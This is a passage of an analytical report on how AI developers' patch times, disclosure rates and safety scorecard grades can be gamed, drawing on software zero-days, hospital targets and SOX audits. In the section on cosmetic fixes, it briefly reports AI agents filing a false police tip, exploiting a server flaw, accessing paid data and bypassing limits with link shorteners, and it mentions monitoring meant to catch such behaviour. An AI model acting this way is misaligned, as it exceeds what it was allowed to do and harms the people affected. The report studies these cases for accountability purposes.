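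The lists have weaknesses that an AI tracker could easily copy. A flaw moves to the closed table when the vendor fixes it, but also when the report is marked "Working as Intended" or "Won't Fix". Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* has one Pixel entry with "N/A" for both the repair date and the repair time. A reader who averages the closed table without checking will count such decisions as repairs or drop them unnoticed.

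Release schedules also affect repair times. Adobe fixed four flaws on 17 November 2025. Project Zero had reported them between mid-September and early November, so the repair times ranged from 12 to 61 days. The difference reflects when the reports arrived more than how hard Adobe worked on each flaw. With only a few flaws per vendor, this kind of luck can easily decide who comes first in a ranking.

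A repair date may also come well before any user is protected. Willis argues that a flaw is fixed for a user only once that user installs the update. The lists therefore include a column for the date of the first user device known to be protected, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed flaws in 2026. Samsung took 36 days to fix one flaw in 2025, and the first phone known to have the fix got it 21 days later.

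The gap between releasing a fix and protecting users should be smaller for developers that run their own models, because they can protect every user at once. It is much larger for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer can publish a corrected version, but thousands of copies of the old one may stay in use, and readers can't tell how many from a published repair date.

### Fixes that leave the flaw in place

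A cosmetic fix removes the reported example but not its cause, so the time to patch stops being counted even though the flaw remains. The best evidence of how often something like this happens in software comes from Project Zero's reviews of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix.

Stone (2022) examined the 18 zero-days that researchers had detected and disclosed in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four of them were variants of zero-days from the year before. She concluded that better patches and tests could have prevented at least half of the 18. In *The ups and downs of 0-days*, Stone (2023) counted 17 variants among the full year's 41 zero-days, or 41 percent, compared with 25 percent in 2020.

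The patches had failed in different ways. For one flaw in Windows and one in the Chromium browser, the vendor had blocked the path used by the sample attack but left the underlying error, so attackers reached it by another path. In Apple's iOS, a patch checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. Developers properly fixed a flaw in Apple's browser engine in 2013 but reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were found using it in 2022. Stone (2022) then traced the flaw's history and called it a "zombie". A record of repair times would show it as closed from 2013 to 2022.

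These figures don't show what share of all patches were cosmetic, because they cover only successful attacks, and attackers have good reason to study recent patches, which show them where to look. The figures also don't show that anyone was gaming a measure. Stone acknowledges that protecting users quickly can conflict with repairing a flaw thoroughly. Measuring speed alone is therefore risky, because any time an engineer spends looking for similar errors elsewhere in the code adds to the measured time to patch.

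More recent cases suggest that the problem persists. Attackers linked to the Russian group APT28 exploited a Windows flaw that Akamai, a security company, detected in January 2026. Microsoft patched it in February. *A Shortcut to Coercion* (Dahan, 2026) found that the patch stopped attackers from running their own code but left a related weakness that could make a victim's computer try to log in to an attacker's server without the victim clicking anything. Judged only against the original report, the repair succeeded and took about a month.

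The weakness Dahan found got its own identification number, and incomplete repairs often disappear from the statistics this way. Netlas' *When Patches Fail* gives the dates for a well-known example in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Researchers demonstrated an attack on 16 May 2025, Microsoft patched the flaws on 8 July, and by 18 July attackers were using variants that bypassed the patch. Microsoft gave the variants new numbers, so the original flaws counted as fixed in 53 days and the time to patch the variants was counted from zero. If the variants are treated as the same problem, it was still open after 63 days.

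### Cosmetic fixes in AI models

The cause of a flaw in an AI model is often spread across billions of numbers that nobody fully understands, so developers may be tempted to block only the reported example. Suppose a researcher shows that a model will reveal a customer's address if asked in a roundabout way. The developer can add a filter that recognises that wording, add a line to the model's standing instructions or train the model to refuse that request. Any of these may stop the example within a day. The fix is cosmetic if the model still reveals the address when someone rewords the request or asks in another language.

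A developer can also make a cosmetic fix by downgrading the flaw's severity so that a longer deadline applies, or by closing the report because the behaviour is "expected". Either takes less work than adding a filter.

The false police tip shows how a narrow fix comes about. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the list did not mention forms. Adding "do not submit forms" would have prevented this tip but done little to prevent other kinds of action that nobody had thought to forbid. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw, accessed data that required a fee and used link-shortening services to get round a limit. In all four cases, a model did something its developer would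 not have wanted, in a way the developer had not blocked.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has built tools that, in the company's tests, blocked all the cases the paper describes. This result is useful, but a cosmetic fix would also produce it. Anthropic set itself a harder condition for turning the internet back on, that its monitoring must "reliably catch behaviors like these". Whether it meets that condition depends on how broadly it interprets "like these".

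Retesting can separate a real repair from a cosmetic one. Before the developer starts work, the tester writes a set of close variants that share the suspected cause but differ in wording, language, task or tools, and keeps most of them secret. The tester runs the original and the variants many times, because the same model can respond differently to the same request, and repeats the whole test after the fix. Invented results might look like this:

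| | Before | After a cosmetic fix | After a real repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18 failures in 20 runs | 0 in 20 | 0 in 20 |
| Secret variants | 160 failures in 200 runs | 150 in 200 | 6 in 200 |

A tester who reran only the original would see no difference between the last two columns. Even for the original, 20 clean runs could miss a remaining flaw. If the flaw still appeared in 10 percent of runs, a tester would get 20 clean runs in a row about 12 percent of the time.

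The tester should also include harmless requests that resemble the flawed ones. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything to do with addresses, including requests for help posting a parcel, would pass the test above. The zombie flaw in Apple's browser engine is a reason to repeat the test after each major update, since training that improves a model in one respect can undo an earlier repair.

Deciding what counts as a close variant takes judgement. If the tester defines the term broadly enough, no repair will ever pass, and a developer could fairly object that the tester is asking it to fix a different problem. Stone recommends that vendors first establish the root cause, then look for other places where it could do harm, and show the planned patch to the person who reported the flaw. AI developers could follow the same order, though they can seldom identify a root cause as exactly as a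 programmer can. If both sides agree on a written list of variants before the repair, at least neither can change what counts afterwards.

### The four-hour target and the veterans' hospitals

Hospitals have been judged on waiting times for decades, and their experience is the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when a delay becomes a target. In the early 2000s the English health service required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours of arrival. Hospitals that missed the target risked a poor public rating, and their chief executives could lose their jobs.

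Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), collected evidence of how hospitals responded. A graph of the time patients spent in emergency departments had a peak at the four-hour mark, where a smooth curve would be falling. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while officials were measuring performance. Others left patients waiting in ambulances outside until the department was confident it could deal with them within four hours, because the clock started only when they came through the door. Those ambulances could not answer other emergency calls, which delayed help for people who did not appear in the emergency department's figures.

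Bevan and Hood describe similar responses to other waiting-time targets. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" recorded response times to bring them under an eight-minute limit. At an eye hospital in Bristol, managers met a target for new patients' first appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital estimated that, over two years, at least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result. An AI developer under pressure to repair newly reported flaws could similarly neglect its retests, which usually have no deadline.

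The US Department of Veterans Affairs aimed to see patients within 14 days, and managers' bonuses and pay rises depended partly on waiting times. In 2014 whistleblowers alleged that staff at its Phoenix hospital were hiding the real delays. That May, the department's inspector general checked a sample of 226 veterans and found that they had waited an average of 115 days for a first primary care appointment, while the hospital's data showed an average of 24.

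The staff had used both weaknesses that affect time to patch. First, they chose the starting date. The wait was supposed to run from the day the patient wanted to be seen, but schedulers entered the date of the next free appointment as the patient's preferred date, which made the recorded wait zero. Second, they left out unfinished cases. The inspector general found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official waiting list, so the reported waits did not include their delays.

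Other facilities had similar problems. A national audit that June found that 13 percent of the scheduling staff interviewed had been told to enter a date other than the one the patient had asked for. More than 57,000 new patients faced waits of at least 90 days. The department's secretary had already resigned. In August the inspector general reported that some patients had died after serious delays, but could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths.

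The auditors also blamed the goal itself. The department did not have enough doctors to see everyone in 14 days, so the bonuses inevitably went to dishonest managers.

### Evidence that time targets can work

Despite these cases, economists who studied the English targets concluded that people should sometimes set a target for a delay.

Carol Propper and colleagues, in *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), studied waits for planned treatment such as hip replacements. From 2001, England set a maximum wait and lowered it in stages from 18 months to 6 by the end of 2005. It published each hospital's results and punished managers who missed the target. Scotland had a very similar health service but did not adopt these policies, so its waits suggest what might have happened in England without them.

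The method compares changes rather than levels. Suppose the share of patients waiting more than six months fell by 10 percentage points in England and by 3 in Scotland over the same years. The 3 points are a guess at what would have happened in England without the targets, and the other 7 are the estimated effect of the targets. Propper and colleagues applied this method to the shares waiting more than 6, 9 and 12 months. The size of the effect depended on whether they used published or unpublished figures, but waits fell more in England than in Scotland with either set.

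Hospitals could have achieved this by neglecting other work, as the eye hospital did. Propper and colleagues tested for that in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010) and found no sign that hospitals had moved effort away from less closely watched work or that patients left hospital in worse health. Health spending in England was also rising quickly, which could explain some of the improvement, so they compared English hospitals with one another and found a stronger response where the targets put more pressure on a hospital. National averages could still hide local harm, such as a few dozen patients losing their sight in one city.

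The four-hour target also has defenders. The National Audit Office reported that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming in. Bevan and Hood cite these figures themselves. The figures come from the hospitals' own records, so the kinds of gaming described above may account for part of the fall.

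Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye avoided that problem in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) by asking whether patients survived, since a hospital cannot easily relabel a death. They started from the same peak just before four hours that Bevan and Hood had treated as a warning sign. Using the rest of the curve, they estimated how long patients would have stayed if there had been no target, and from that worked out which stays the target had shortened and by how much. (The statistical test for such peaks needs an account of its own.)

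Gruber, Hoe and Stoye found that the target cut the affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, since doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital, some of them probably only to meet the target. Yet mortality among the affected patients fell by 14 percent. The researchers then compared patients with different conditions, and hospitals that were more and less crowded, and the evidence suggested that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, had saved lives.

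The result depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the target, because every English emergency department had to meet it, so none could serve as a comparison. It also leaves out anyone whose ambulance queued outside before the clock started. Still, a 14 percent fall in deaths is large, and it came with the pattern that looks most like gaming. The peak shows that staff were responding to the time limit, and some of what they did because of it helped patients.

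One difference between the English emergency departments and Phoenix is that the English target was within reach. The English hospitals could meet it, or nearly meet it, by treating people sooner, while the veterans' hospitals lacked the doctors to do so. The English target was also close to what mattered. Waiting is itself dangerous for a very sick person, so finishing sooner helped patients even when a manager wanted it for the wrong reason.

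Some of an AI developer's response times make better targets than others. Telling people sooner that a model has sent them false information, or switching off a process that might do it again, helps almost regardless of the developer's motive, and there are few ways to do either badly. Time to full repair is a worse target, because a developer rushing to meet a 30-day limit may find it quickest to block only the reported example, which leaves the people who rely on the model no safer than before.

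## Disclosure rates and selective openness

Outsiders can retest a repair only if they know about the flaw, and they often depend on the developer to tell them. A disclosure rate should show how much of what a developer knows it passes on:

disclosure rate = items disclosed / items known

A developer that knows of 20 flaws and publishes 8 has a disclosure rate of 40 percent. Readers see only the 8, so they cannot tell a developer that published 8 of 8 from one that published 8 of 200.

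If customers start to reward a high rate, the developer could explain the other 12 flaws promptly and in full. It could also do any of the following:

| What the developer does | Disclosed | Known | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Closes the testing team that would have found 10 of the unpublished flaws | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Lists each published flaw twice, once for each product it affects | 16 | 28 | 57% |
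| Adds 20 trivial flaws, such as broken links in help pages | 28 | 40 | 70% |
| Publishes the other 12 three years later, after retiring the model | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Publishes one vague sentence about each of the other 12 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

Closing the testing team doubles the disclosure rate but does the most damage, because 10 real flaws stay in the product undetected. A tracker can deal with late publication by setting a time limit and with splitting by defining the unit, but it is much harder to notice that a developer has stopped looking for flaws.

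### Why silence should give a firm away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that readers may not need to see the denominator of a disclosure rate, because they can draw conclusions from a firm's silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

Suppose three AI developers have tested their models for safety and scored 90, 60 and 30. Customers know the three scores but not which developer got which, and they value each developer at the score they expect it to have. A developer can publish its score or say nothing, but it can't lie, because customers could check.

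Suppose customers know that three developers scored 90, 60 and 30, but not which developer got which score. If all three stay silent, customers expect 60 from each, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. Customers then expect 45 from each of the other two, the average of 60 and 30, so the developer with 60 publishes too. Everyone can then work out that the one silent developer scored 30.

Disclosure laws would be unnecessary if AI markets worked like this example, which assumes that publishing does a developer no harm. Suppose instead that a developer that publishes loses 20 points to lawsuits and bad press. The best developer still publishes, because it keeps 70 points (90 − 20), more than the 60 it would get by staying silent. The middle developer stays silent, because it would have 40 points after publishing and 45 if it didn't publish. If the loss were only 10 points, the middle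 developer would keep 50 and would publish.

### Silence with an innocent explanation

Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that unravelling can also stop because customers do not know whether a silent firm has anything to disclose. Suppose half of all developers have never run the safety test, and the rest are equally likely to have scored 90, 60 or 30. An untested model would score 60 on average.

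Developers that scored 90 or 60 still publish. The silent ones are the untested half of the market and the sixth that scored 30, so customers expect a silent developer to score

(1/2 × 60 + 1/6 × 30) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 52.5

A developer that scored 30 therefore gains 22.5 points in customers' estimates by hiding its result and looking like a developer that never took the test. If only a tenth of developers had skipped the test, customers would expect a score of 37.5 from a developer that published nothing, and hiding a score of 30 would gain only 7.5 points.

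As in the situation Dye described, customers usually can't tell whether an AI developer that reported no incidents for a year had none, didn't look for them, or withheld them.

Forcing developers to publish every result would expose the ones that scored 30, but it could also give developers less reason to test. When disclosure is voluntary, customers value an untested developer at 52.5. If it runs the test and publishes only a result of 90 or 60, it can expect an average value of 67.5, a gain of 15 before the expense of the test. When disclosure is compulsory, customers know that a silent developer has not tested, and they value it at 60. A developer that tests can also expect an average of 60, so it gains nothing to offset the expense. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly warns that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may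 deter some developers from testing rigorously. Developers have other reasons to test, such as finding flaws before customers do, and a law can require testing as well as disclosure.

People can also misread silence when they know someone is holding something back. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to another player, the receiver, or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

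Every receiver knew that the sender had a number, so Dye's problem did not arise and receivers should have learned to treat silence as a 1. Senders showed their high numbers but often withheld low ones. This worked because many receivers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high. Repeated feedback about the true numbers made receivers more sceptical.

A company choosing an AI supplier has more at stake and more time to think than the receivers in the laboratory did. But it rarely gets the feedback that helped them, since it may never learn what a developer knew and didn't disclose.

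### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores every developer on the same 100 questions, with one point for each adequate public answer, so the denominator is public. The score measures the share of questions answered, which differs from the share of known problems disclosed, so a developer could answer 95 questions well and still conceal its worst incident.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

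The fall from 2024 is smaller than the headline figure of 17 points suggests. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, acknowledges that the criteria changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were entirely new. The companies changed too, and nine have scores for both years. The published changes for eight of them average a fall of just under 6 points, about a third of the headline figure, and the ninth, AI21 Labs, also fell slightly. That average includes large movements in both directions: Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

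Some of the fall came from closing a loophole. Earlier editions gave a point for describing a model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". To earn it in the 2025 edition, developers must say which capabilities they specifically trained the model to have. A developer that gave the same vague answer in both years would have lost the point without becoming less open.

Other losses reflected real drops in disclosure. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. It also described its hardware less exactly, but lost no point for this. In 2024 it listed 768 chips of one type and 2,048 of another. In 2025, for a newer model, it gave "about 1,500 processors" and a rough split between two suppliers.

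Whether a company writes its own report also affects its score. Fourteen companies wrote their own reports for the 2024 edition, but only seven did in 2025. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, and those companies scored about half as much on average. This is partly because a company can reveal things in its own report that no outsider could find. The companies that declined may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues tested this second explanation with six indicators that depend on public material, such as terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others averaged 3.5.

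Companies could also respond to their draft scores, and doing so raised their scores by 9.7 points on average. Much of that gain probably reflects useful new information, so calling it gaming would be unfair. But differences between developers' scores also partly reflect how many hours each spent on the form.

The 2025 rules also give a point to a developer that says it lacks a piece of information and names the company that has it. This is fair to a small developer that rents its computers and can't measure their electricity use, but it lets a developer earn the point without the public learning how much electricity the computers use.

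Anthropic answered 27 of the questions with one sentence saying that the information was proprietary. This answer earns no points but is more useful than a blank, because it suggests that the developer has the information and chose to withhold it. That removes the innocent explanation on which Dye's argument depends, which is that the developer may not have the information.

### What developers choose to reveal

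Which questions the companies answered is more informative than the average. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Good capability results help sell a model, while Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could increase a company's exposure to lawsuits.

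A system card published after people have started using a model comes too late to help them decide whether to use it, so the Index's criteria include publishing risk results at release. A card published on time can still lack detail. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how the company detected misuse and when it warned, suspended or banned users, but the card for o3, a later model, had much less on this subject. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. These findings concern the flagship models of May 2025, before the new reporting laws could have had much effect.

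Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were the most open. They included the top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, although Amazon, which the researchers put in the same group, scored only 39. A bank that buys a model takes on some of its risks and may have staff who question the developer about them, whereas someone using a free chatbot rarely asks where the training data came from. This pattern would fit the unravelling argument if the argument held only for attentive buyers, but four companies are too few to prove that.

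Developers are also more forthcoming about other people's misconduct than their own. The Future of Life Institute found no incident-reporting frameworks at five American developers, but it did find eight OpenAI reports since February 2024 on people who had misused the company's systems, and similar reports from Anthropic and Google. These reports help defenders, and the companies deserve credit for them. But catching a criminal is also better publicity for a developer than having its own agent break into a server. A disclosure rate that combined both kinds of report would reward companies for reporting other people's misconduct, which is easier.

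A developer that discloses its own failure can end up worse off than a rival that keeps quiet. Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. After OpenAI described its part in the Hugging Face breach, outsiders wanted to know how strong the test environment had been, how soon the company noticed and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. These questions were reasonable, but a company that had said nothing would not have faced them.

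### Financial control reports

For two decades, American companies have had to disclose weaknesses in their accounting, and researchers have checked how many did. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, which are the rules and procedures meant to keep serious errors out of the accounts. Auditors must also give an opinion on these controls. *Disclosure behavior of non-restating firms* (Janssen, 2018) defines a material weakness as a missing or faulty control that could let a significant misstatement into the accounts. If managers or auditors find one, the company must disclose it in its annual report.

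Outsiders normally can't tell whether a company had a weakness to disclose. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) got around this by studying companies that later restated their accounts, meaning they withdrew and corrected published figures. According to Janssen, the pair read each restatement notice from late 2004 to 2009 and kept the 78 percent in which they could trace the error to a control weakness. Every company in the final sample therefore had a weakness to report.

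Only 32.4 percent of the companies had reported a weakness in their controls while they were publishing the wrong figures. The rest had declared their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness also fell over time, so Rice and Weber warn that a decline in reported weaknesses may not mean controls have improved.

Some managers and auditors had probably missed the problem, so not all of this silence was deliberate, but incentives also seem to have mattered. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money or paid their auditors more for other services. They were more likely to report one if they had new managers or auditors, and Janssen suggests this may be because the newcomers could blame their predecessors. Rice and Weber also found that larger companies reported less often, but Janssen found the opposite in a sample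 without the same check on each restatement, so the effect of size is uncertain.

The 32.4 percent figure may underestimate the rate for all companies with weaknesses. A company that reported a weakness and fixed it in time might never have had to restate its accounts, so it would not be in the sample.

*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) then examined whether these companies had faced any consequences for not disclosing their weaknesses. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, the study covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a weakness beforehand and 525 had not, but 314 of the 525 admitted to having had one when they restated. So of the 448 companies that acknowledged a weakness at some point, 30 percent had warned investors in advance,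 close to the share in the earlier study.

The companies that had given a warning fared worse.

| After the restatement | How much more likely if the company had warned investors |
|---|---|
| Action by the Securities and Exchange Commission | About 6% |
| Class action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| Change of chief executive or finance chief | 15 to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6 to 9% |

These comparisons allow for the size of the error, how long it lasted and how the stock market reacted. Silent companies were no more likely to suffer penalties even when there was evidence that the misstatement was intentional. Rice and colleagues think the warnings made it hard for managers to claim later that they had not known about the problem. An AI developer that reports a near miss and then has a similar incident could face the same difficulty.

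But the study does not show that candour is a mistake overall. It covers only companies that had to restate their accounts, so most of the candid ones had reported a problem and then failed to prevent its consequences. Punishing them more harshly may be partly fair. Companies that reported a weakness and fixed it in time may have avoided all four outcomes, but the comparison excludes them. The candid companies may also have been in worse shape in ways the researchers could not measure.

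The warnings companies did give were informative. The American Accounting Association (2017) describes a study of about 14,000 audit opinions on large and mid-sized companies, which found that reported weaknesses were associated with a higher risk of fraud being revealed within three years. Investors could therefore learn much more from a reported weakness than from a report that found none.

### What would make candour pay

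In the three-developer example, cutting the cost of publishing from 20 to 10 was enough to make the middle developer publish. Kolt and colleagues propose several ways to lower this cost for AI developers. One is a legal safe harbour, which would protect a company from liability arising from its reports. A narrow version could stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but still let them sue on other evidence.

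Another proposal is to remove developers' names from reports that go to rivals and outside experts, while letting suitable government bodies see the names. This would spare a candid developer some embarrassment but also deny it any credit, since customers can't prefer an honest supplier if they don't know which one it is. Anonymous reports are good for spreading lessons, but they do little to make a developer's silence look suspicious.

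Kolt and colleagues also propose reciprocity, under which a developer would receive safety information from the others only if it contributed some. This gives developers a reason to join, but they could qualify by contributing trivial information, so someone would have to judge the quality of each contribution. Kolt and colleagues describe a bond as well, which developers would pay at the start and get back in stages for taking part in good faith. A developer that stopped sharing information would lose money even if nobody discovered what it was hiding.

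None of these measures is likely to get the worst developer to publish. In the example, it would gain nothing by publishing even if publishing were free. Only a legal duty would make it disclose, and Sarbanes-Oxley shows that such a duty may achieve little unless the authorities punish the failures to disclose that they discover. Rice and colleagues call for stricter enforcement but concede that it would be difficult because assessing controls involves so much judgement.

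Customers and regulators could also ask developers to say how much they are withholding. A developer might state that it ran 14 safety tests on a model and published 9, or that it knows of 30 serious flaws and has described 12. It would not have to reveal anything dangerous, but it could no longer appear to have nothing to disclose. The statement might be false, so an auditor would need to compare it with internal records, and the law would need to penalize lying.

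### Is a low rate worse than an empty one?

Suppose two developers each know of 20 serious flaws. Company E publishes four of them, with the cause, the dates and a test that outsiders can repeat, so its disclosure rate is 20 percent. Company F publishes one sentence about each flaw, such as "we improved the reliability of our agents", and its disclosure rate is 100 percent.

Engineers elsewhere can learn more from Company E's detailed reports on four flaws than from Company F's list. The list gives the number of flaws if it is complete, but nobody can tell whether it is. Company E may have picked the four flaws that embarrass it least, so its detailed reports don't prove good faith.

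A disclosure rate of 20 percent at least prompts readers to ask about the other 16 flaws, whereas a rate of 100 percent may satisfy them. Research on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that meeting a formal requirement can similarly protect managers from blame when things go wrong, though the research is about governance standards in general rather than vague disclosure. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared companies that had to meet all of the act's standards with others that had a temporary and largely arbitrary exemption. After the act, exempt companies became 45 percent more likely to replace their chief executives following a restatement, while companies under the full rules became 26 percent less likely to do so.

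A high disclosure rate made up of entries that say little is usually worse than an honest low rate, at least where customers or regulators reward the rate. A tracker can reduce the problem by counting an entry only if it contains a detail that an outsider could show to be false, such as a date, the name of the affected model or the share of test runs that failed.

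## Scorecard grades

Few customers or legislators have time to read and assess everything an AI developer discloses, so most rely on someone else to turn the evidence into a grade. The grade depends on how the grader collects the evidence, weighs it and rounds the total, and a developer can try to influence each step.

### How the Future of Life Institute makes a grade

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. In April they also sent each company a 34-question survey, mostly about whistleblowing and safety testing, and five companies answered.

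The institute gave this evidence to seven outside experts, most of them professors who study AI or its governance. Each reviewer graded the companies in the domains closest to their expertise. They gave one letter for a whole domain rather than a mark for each indicator, and they could weigh the indicators in a domain as they liked. The institute turned the letters into numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F). It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains:

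overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) / 6

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
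| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

The letter grades are less exact than they look. Judging by the published scores, grades always appear to be rounded down, which would explain why OpenAI's 2.28 gets a C when a C+ requires 2.3. In the December 2025 edition it scored 2.31 and got a C+, so a drop of 0.03, about 1 percent, lowered its grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C, although the institute's own text calls the same score a C+ in one place.

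A one-step change in one domain, such as from C to C+, moves the overall score by 0.05 or slightly more. An increase of that size would have lifted OpenAI to a C+, Anthropic to a B- and xAI out of the failing grades. A different panel could easily produce such a difference. Two of the eight reviewers from December had left by the summer, and one had joined. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of a change came from the reviewers rather than the companies.

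The choice of domains matters more. Every company did badly in Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Without that domain, Anthropic's average would be at least 2.85, a B-. The institute has good reasons to include it, but a customer who only cares whether a chatbot protects private data might prefer a different average.

### Cheap and expensive indicators

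Some indicators are much easier than others to satisfy without changing how a company builds, tests or monitors its models. The table groups all 37 by how easy this is. The grouping is a judgement, and a few indicators could reasonably go in a neighbouring row.

| Cost of scoring well without changing conduct | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Low: sign, answer or publish something (15) | The four on safety frameworks; a strategy for existential safety; publishing a whistleblowing policy; the quality of that policy; publishing system prompts (a model's standing instructions); publishing a specification of how models should behave; reporting to the G7; signing the EU Code of Practice; signing the 2024 Seoul safety commitments; endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence; answering the institute's survey; speaking publicly about extreme risks |
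| Medium: some real work, with room for appearance (10) | Four sets of safety benchmarks; watermarking; bug bounties; tests for dangerous capabilities; explaining how testers drew those capabilities out; incident reporting; positions on safety laws |
| High: hard to do without changing conduct (12) | Experiments on whether a model helps people do harm; independent review of safety tests; outside testing before release; protecting safeguards from fine-tuning; user privacy; major incidents and the response to them; military use; internal monitoring; safety research; support for outside research; company structure; treatment of past whistleblowers |

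The companies' record fits this order fairly well. Seven of the nine have signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish a safety framework, but two of them, Z.ai and Mistral, still had not done so two years later. Reviewers found that none of the nine had run experiments on whether its current flagship model helps people do harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

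Signing a code or statement can still have drawbacks for a company. Meta declined to sign the EU code, and a company that hopes to build superintelligence would find it awkward to endorse a statement calling for a ban on it. Among the leaders of the nine companies, only Z.ai's chief executive has endorsed the statement.

The published grades can be used to estimate roughly how much a developer could raise its standing through indicators that take little effort to improve. Suppose that reviewers weigh all the indicators in a domain equally, and that Mistral, which came last, changes only the low-effort indicators, raising each to the best grade any company earned in that domain.

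| Domain | Cheap indicators | Mistral's grade | Best grade | Mistral's new domain score | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 4 of 4 | F (0) | B- (2.7) | 2.70 | +0.45 |
| Information Sharing | 8 of 10 | D- (0.7) | B+ (3.3) | 2.78 | +0.35 |
| Governance | 2 of 4 | F (0) | B (3.0) | 1.50 | +0.25 |
| Existential Safety | 1 of 4 | F (0) | D+ (1.3) | 0.33 | +0.05 |
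| Risk Assessment and Current Harms | None | F (0) | | 0 | 0 |

Mistral's overall score would rise from 0.33 to 1.43. The letter grades don't show how close each domain was to the next grade, so the true score could be as low as 1.25. Either way, Mistral would move from last place to roughly level with Meta in fourth without running any more safety tests.

A small gain can also change a company's overall grade. xAI answered the survey in 2025 but not in 2026. With equal weights, going from an F to an A on that one indicator would add 4.0 / 10 / 6, or about 0.07, to its overall score. This would raise the score from 0.65 to 0.72 and the grade from an F to a D-.

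The reviewers' freedom to choose weights is the main protection against this. They gave the four companies without a published framework only slight credit for signing other commitments, which one reviewer called "generic". They marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement even though its whistleblowing policy reads reasonably well. If the weights were fixed and public, Mistral could calculate which documents would raise its grade most. Because the weights are discretionary, Mistral and everyone else have to guess, and a company that thinks its grade is unfair has no calculation to check.

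Meta's recent rise shows how hard it is to tell better paperwork from better practice. Between December 2025 and July 2026, it moved from sixth place to fourth. Its grades rose from D- to D+ for Information Sharing and from D+ to C- for Safety Frameworks. It also ran more internal and external tests, which helped raise its Risk Assessment grade from D to D+, so the improvement was not only in paperwork. But its grade fell from D+ to D- in Current Harms, the domain meant to measure actual results. The institute had just added two indicators to that domain, on major incidents and military use, so the fall doesn't prove that Meta's products had become more harmful.

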